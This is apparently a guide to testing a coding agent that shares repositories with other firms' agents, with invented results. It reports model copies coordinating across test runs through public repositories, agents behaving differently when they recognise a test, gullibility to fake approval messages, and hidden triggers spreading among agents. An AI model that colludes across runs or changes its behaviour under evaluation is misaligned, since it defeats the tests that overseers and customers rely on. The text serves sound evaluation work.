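Suppose a developer has built a coding agent that customers will use in repositories shared with other firms. A typical workspace will contain the new agent and four partner agents. The numbers of runs below follow from the arithmetic of sampling and coverage, but the results are invented.

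The developer first searches customers' workspaces to identify the partners, and lists 16 agent products and how often each occurs. Any list will fit the workspaces it came from, so the developer then checks another 100 workspaces, chosen at random, and finds no agent missing from the list. Unlisted agents are therefore probably present in no more than 3% of workspaces. This step requires no test runs, and it can reveal that the developer has been preparing for the wrong partners.

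The developer next defines which failures count by pairing each operation with a property, following Ma and colleagues. When the new agent edits a file, no other firm may lose unfinished work. When it answers another agent, it may reveal only what that agent's owner is entitled to see. A tester can check both properties from the record of a run. The developer should agree with customers on how many failures are acceptable before seeing any results, because the answer depends on what the files are worth and who would be harmed.

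**Solo baseline.** The agent does 400 jobs alone, given all the information for each job and the instructions it will have in customers' workspaces. If it completes 80%, its true completion rate is probably within 4 points of that. The test can also reveal faults that occur even without partners, such as losing files or misreading permissions, which are easier to find here than in a team.

To test a new agent with every pair of 16 partners, the developer can arrange the partners into 20 groups of four so that each pair shares exactly one group. The developer adds the new agent to each group and runs each team 29 times, which makes 580 runs. Each partner belongs to five groups, so the new agent works with it 145 times. If the two clash in 2% of runs, the developer has about a 95% chance of seeing a clash at least once. A clash that also requires a particular second partner can appear in only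 29 runs, so it would have to occur in about 10% of them for the same chance of detection. The developer should vary which agent starts, since speaking order affected results in the maze experiments.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but agents can violate this assumption. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. The developer therefore has to give each run a fresh copy of the workspace and block every place where one run could leave a message for the next.

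**Random teams and held-out partners.** The developer now draws 300 teams at random, weighting each partner by how often it occurs in customers' workspaces, and runs each team once. If none fail, the failure rate for such teams is probably below 1%. Up to 3% of workspaces may contain an unlisted agent, and assuming that all of these fail raises the limit to about 4%. The 1% and 3% limits each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined limit has at least 90% confidence.

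For a first look at unlisted agents, the developer obtains five that nobody used while building or adjusting the new agent, and runs 59 jobs with each. If no job fails, the developer can put the failure rate with each of the five at no more than about 5%. The test can also reveal that the new agent has learned habits that suit only familiar partners. But five agents are a small sample. Even if the developer had chosen them at random and all five worked well, up to 45% of unlisted agents might still cause trouble.

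**Partners that adapt.** Some partners keep notes from one job to the next, so a single job is too short a test. The developer runs 59 series of ten jobs with a note-keeping partner and changes the partner's instructions after the fifth job in each series. This can reveal an agent that keeps relying on an arrangement its partner has dropped. If no series contains a failure, the true share of series with failures is probably below about 5%. The 590 jobs count as only 59 trials because the jobs in a series affect one another.

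**Harmless rewordings.** To check whether wording alone changes the result, the developer writes each of 20 requests in five ways and runs each version twice. Two runs of the same version can also differ by chance, so the developer compares how often results differ within a version and between versions of the same request. If they differ in 9% of pairs with identical wording and 24% of pairs with different wording, the agent is sensitive to phrasing, and its reliability will depend on how customers phrase their requests.

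**A search for bad partners.** An automated search has 200 runs to find a partner with which the agent fails, and it uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new partner. It may use only partners that can complete the job with at least one teammate, which rules out pure saboteurs. The search can uncover rare weaknesses, such as a tendency to believe any message stating that a person has approved a change. To check how thorough the search is, the developer plants one fault in each of ten copies of the agent and repeats the search on every copy. Including the search on the original agent, this takes 2,200 runs.

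A language model can do much of the work of reading these records. On 100 records, the auditing model that Ma and colleagues used found all 44 planted failures. Another model with the same instructions found only 18, so the developer has to test the auditor too. The better auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 records without a planted failure. Some of these may be real faults, so a person would have to check them.

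If any step leads to a repair, the developer can't reuse the runs that revealed the fault as proof that the repaired agent is safe. The agent has changed, so the developer needs fresh runs to estimate the limits on its failure rates.

The agent is released in three stages. For the first 300 live jobs, it only proposes changes. For the next 3,000, it can make changes after a person approves them. After that, it gets its normal permissions. A failure that the reviewer stops still counts against the agent, because a busier reviewer might have let it through. The stages can reveal faults that depend on real customers, long histories or partners that no tester thought of.

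The developer should also limit how many workspaces move to the next stage at once. Anderson warns that agents sharing an environment may all go wrong together if something in it sets them off, such as a hidden trigger or an idea that spreads between agents. This could happen without warning, even after thousands of successful jobs.

The table gives a sentence that the developer could honestly publish after each step.

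| Step | Runs | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Partners and failures | None | "We prepared for 16 partner agents and found no others in 100 randomly chosen workspaces." |
| Solo baseline | 400 | "Alone, our agent completes about 80% of these jobs." |
| Every pair | 580 | "Our agent worked with every pair of listed partners, and one partner's files were at risk until we made a repair." |
| Random teams | 300 | "We saw no listed failure in 300 random teams, so the rate for such teams is probably below 1%." |
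| Held-out partners | 295 | "We saw no listed failure with five agents that we had not used in development." |
| Adapting partners | 590 | "We saw no listed failure in 59 series of jobs in which the partner's instructions changed." |
| Rewordings | 200 | "Rewording a request changed the result more often than repeating it did." |
| Search | 2,200 | "Our search found no partner that causes a listed failure. It found nine of ten planted faults." |
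| Staged release | 3,300 live jobs | "Reviewers stopped two failures, and none reached another firm." |

The plan has 4,565 test runs. If the agents in each run use a total of 1.5 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, a run costs $16 and the whole plan about $73,000, at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The search accounts for half of that, so a developer with less money could plant fewer faults and accept a rougher estimate of what the search misses.

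### Agents that recognise a test

The published sentences could mislead customers if the agents recognised the tests and behaved differently in them.

Anthropic measures this by examining a model's internal activity during its audits. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the latest figures:

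| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Checking only what a model writes is not enough. In its audit, Anthropic found that Opus 5 mentioned being in a test less often than the earlier models it was compared with, yet about a third of its transcripts scored 6 or more on the internal measure.

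cheema objects that these figures do not show how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The affected choice might be trivial, or it might be the decision not to delete a file. Without this information, a tester can't correct a measured failure rate.

A cautious tester could discard the runs in which an agent recognised the test. If 43% of the 300 random runs were affected, 171 would remain, and the limit would rise from 1% to 1.7%. In a team, however, any of the five agents might recognise the test. If each did so 43% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.57⁵ = 6% of runs would be unaffected, leaving 18 runs and a limit of about 15%. The agents all see much the same situation, so they would probably tend to recognise the test together, and the limit is likely to be between 1.7% and 15%.

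Even this may be too favourable, because an agent is perhaps most likely to suspect a test when a situation looks contrived, such as when two firms' agents have completely incompatible orders. The developer most wants to see natural behaviour in those same situations. If the developer discards the runs in which an agent suspected a test, the remaining runs would be the uneventful ones, and their low failure rate would be weak evidence of how agents behave in conflicts.

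More realistic tests can help. Anthropic bases some of its audit scenarios on real internal sessions. With customers' permission, a developer could similarly start test runs from copies of their past work.

The staged release gives a more direct check. Serious failures are too rare to compare between tests and live work, so the developer can compare small slips instead. Suppose the agent edits a file without first claiming it in 4% of test runs and in 12% of the first 300 live jobs. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may have recognised the tests, or live jobs may be harder. In either case, the developer could no longer rely on the test results and should keep human approval in place.

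### Partners that change after the test

A test result also applies only to the model versions tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, so the gaps were 84 and 69 days.

Suppose each of the 16 partners on the developer's list changes every 77 days on average. There is then a change roughly every five days. Each change affects five of the 20 teams, and repeating their tests takes 5 × 29 = 145 runs. That is about 11,000 runs a year, more than twice as many as in the original plan. The true number may be lower because several products can run on one model and change on the same day, so one rerun of a team can cover more than one change.

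A partner can change in the middle of a job. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. Anthropic found that the complete system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures of conduct, because Opus 4.8 behaves less well. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing serious harm. Because of this switching, developers should test partners with their filters on, as customers will use them. Anthropic ran its teamwork tests of Opus 5 without the filters.

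New information alone can change a risk assessment. In July, Anthropic assessed the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. It raised this to low in the card for version 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. News of a failure elsewhere can likewise make an old test inadequate if the test did not cover that failure.

The developer can decide in advance what each kind of change requires.

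| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer's own agent has a new model, new tools or new instructions | The whole plan |
| A listed partner has a new version | The five teams that include it, before customers' agents switch if possible |
| An unlisted agent appears in customers' workspaces | New teams that pair it with every listed partner, and a new random sample |
| An incident reveals a failure that nobody had tested for | A search of the saved records for that failure, then new runs if the records can't settle it |
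| Nothing, as far as the developer knows | A new random sample every three months |

The last row is necessary because another firm can edit its agent's instructions without telling anyone. The developer could detect some of these changes sooner by giving every partner the same ten short jobs each night and comparing how it claims files, answers questions and hands over work. If a partner's behaviour changes, the developer should retest that partner's five teams, even if its version number is the same. The published sentences should include the test date and a list of versions, so that customers can see when a result no longer covers the agents in their workspace.
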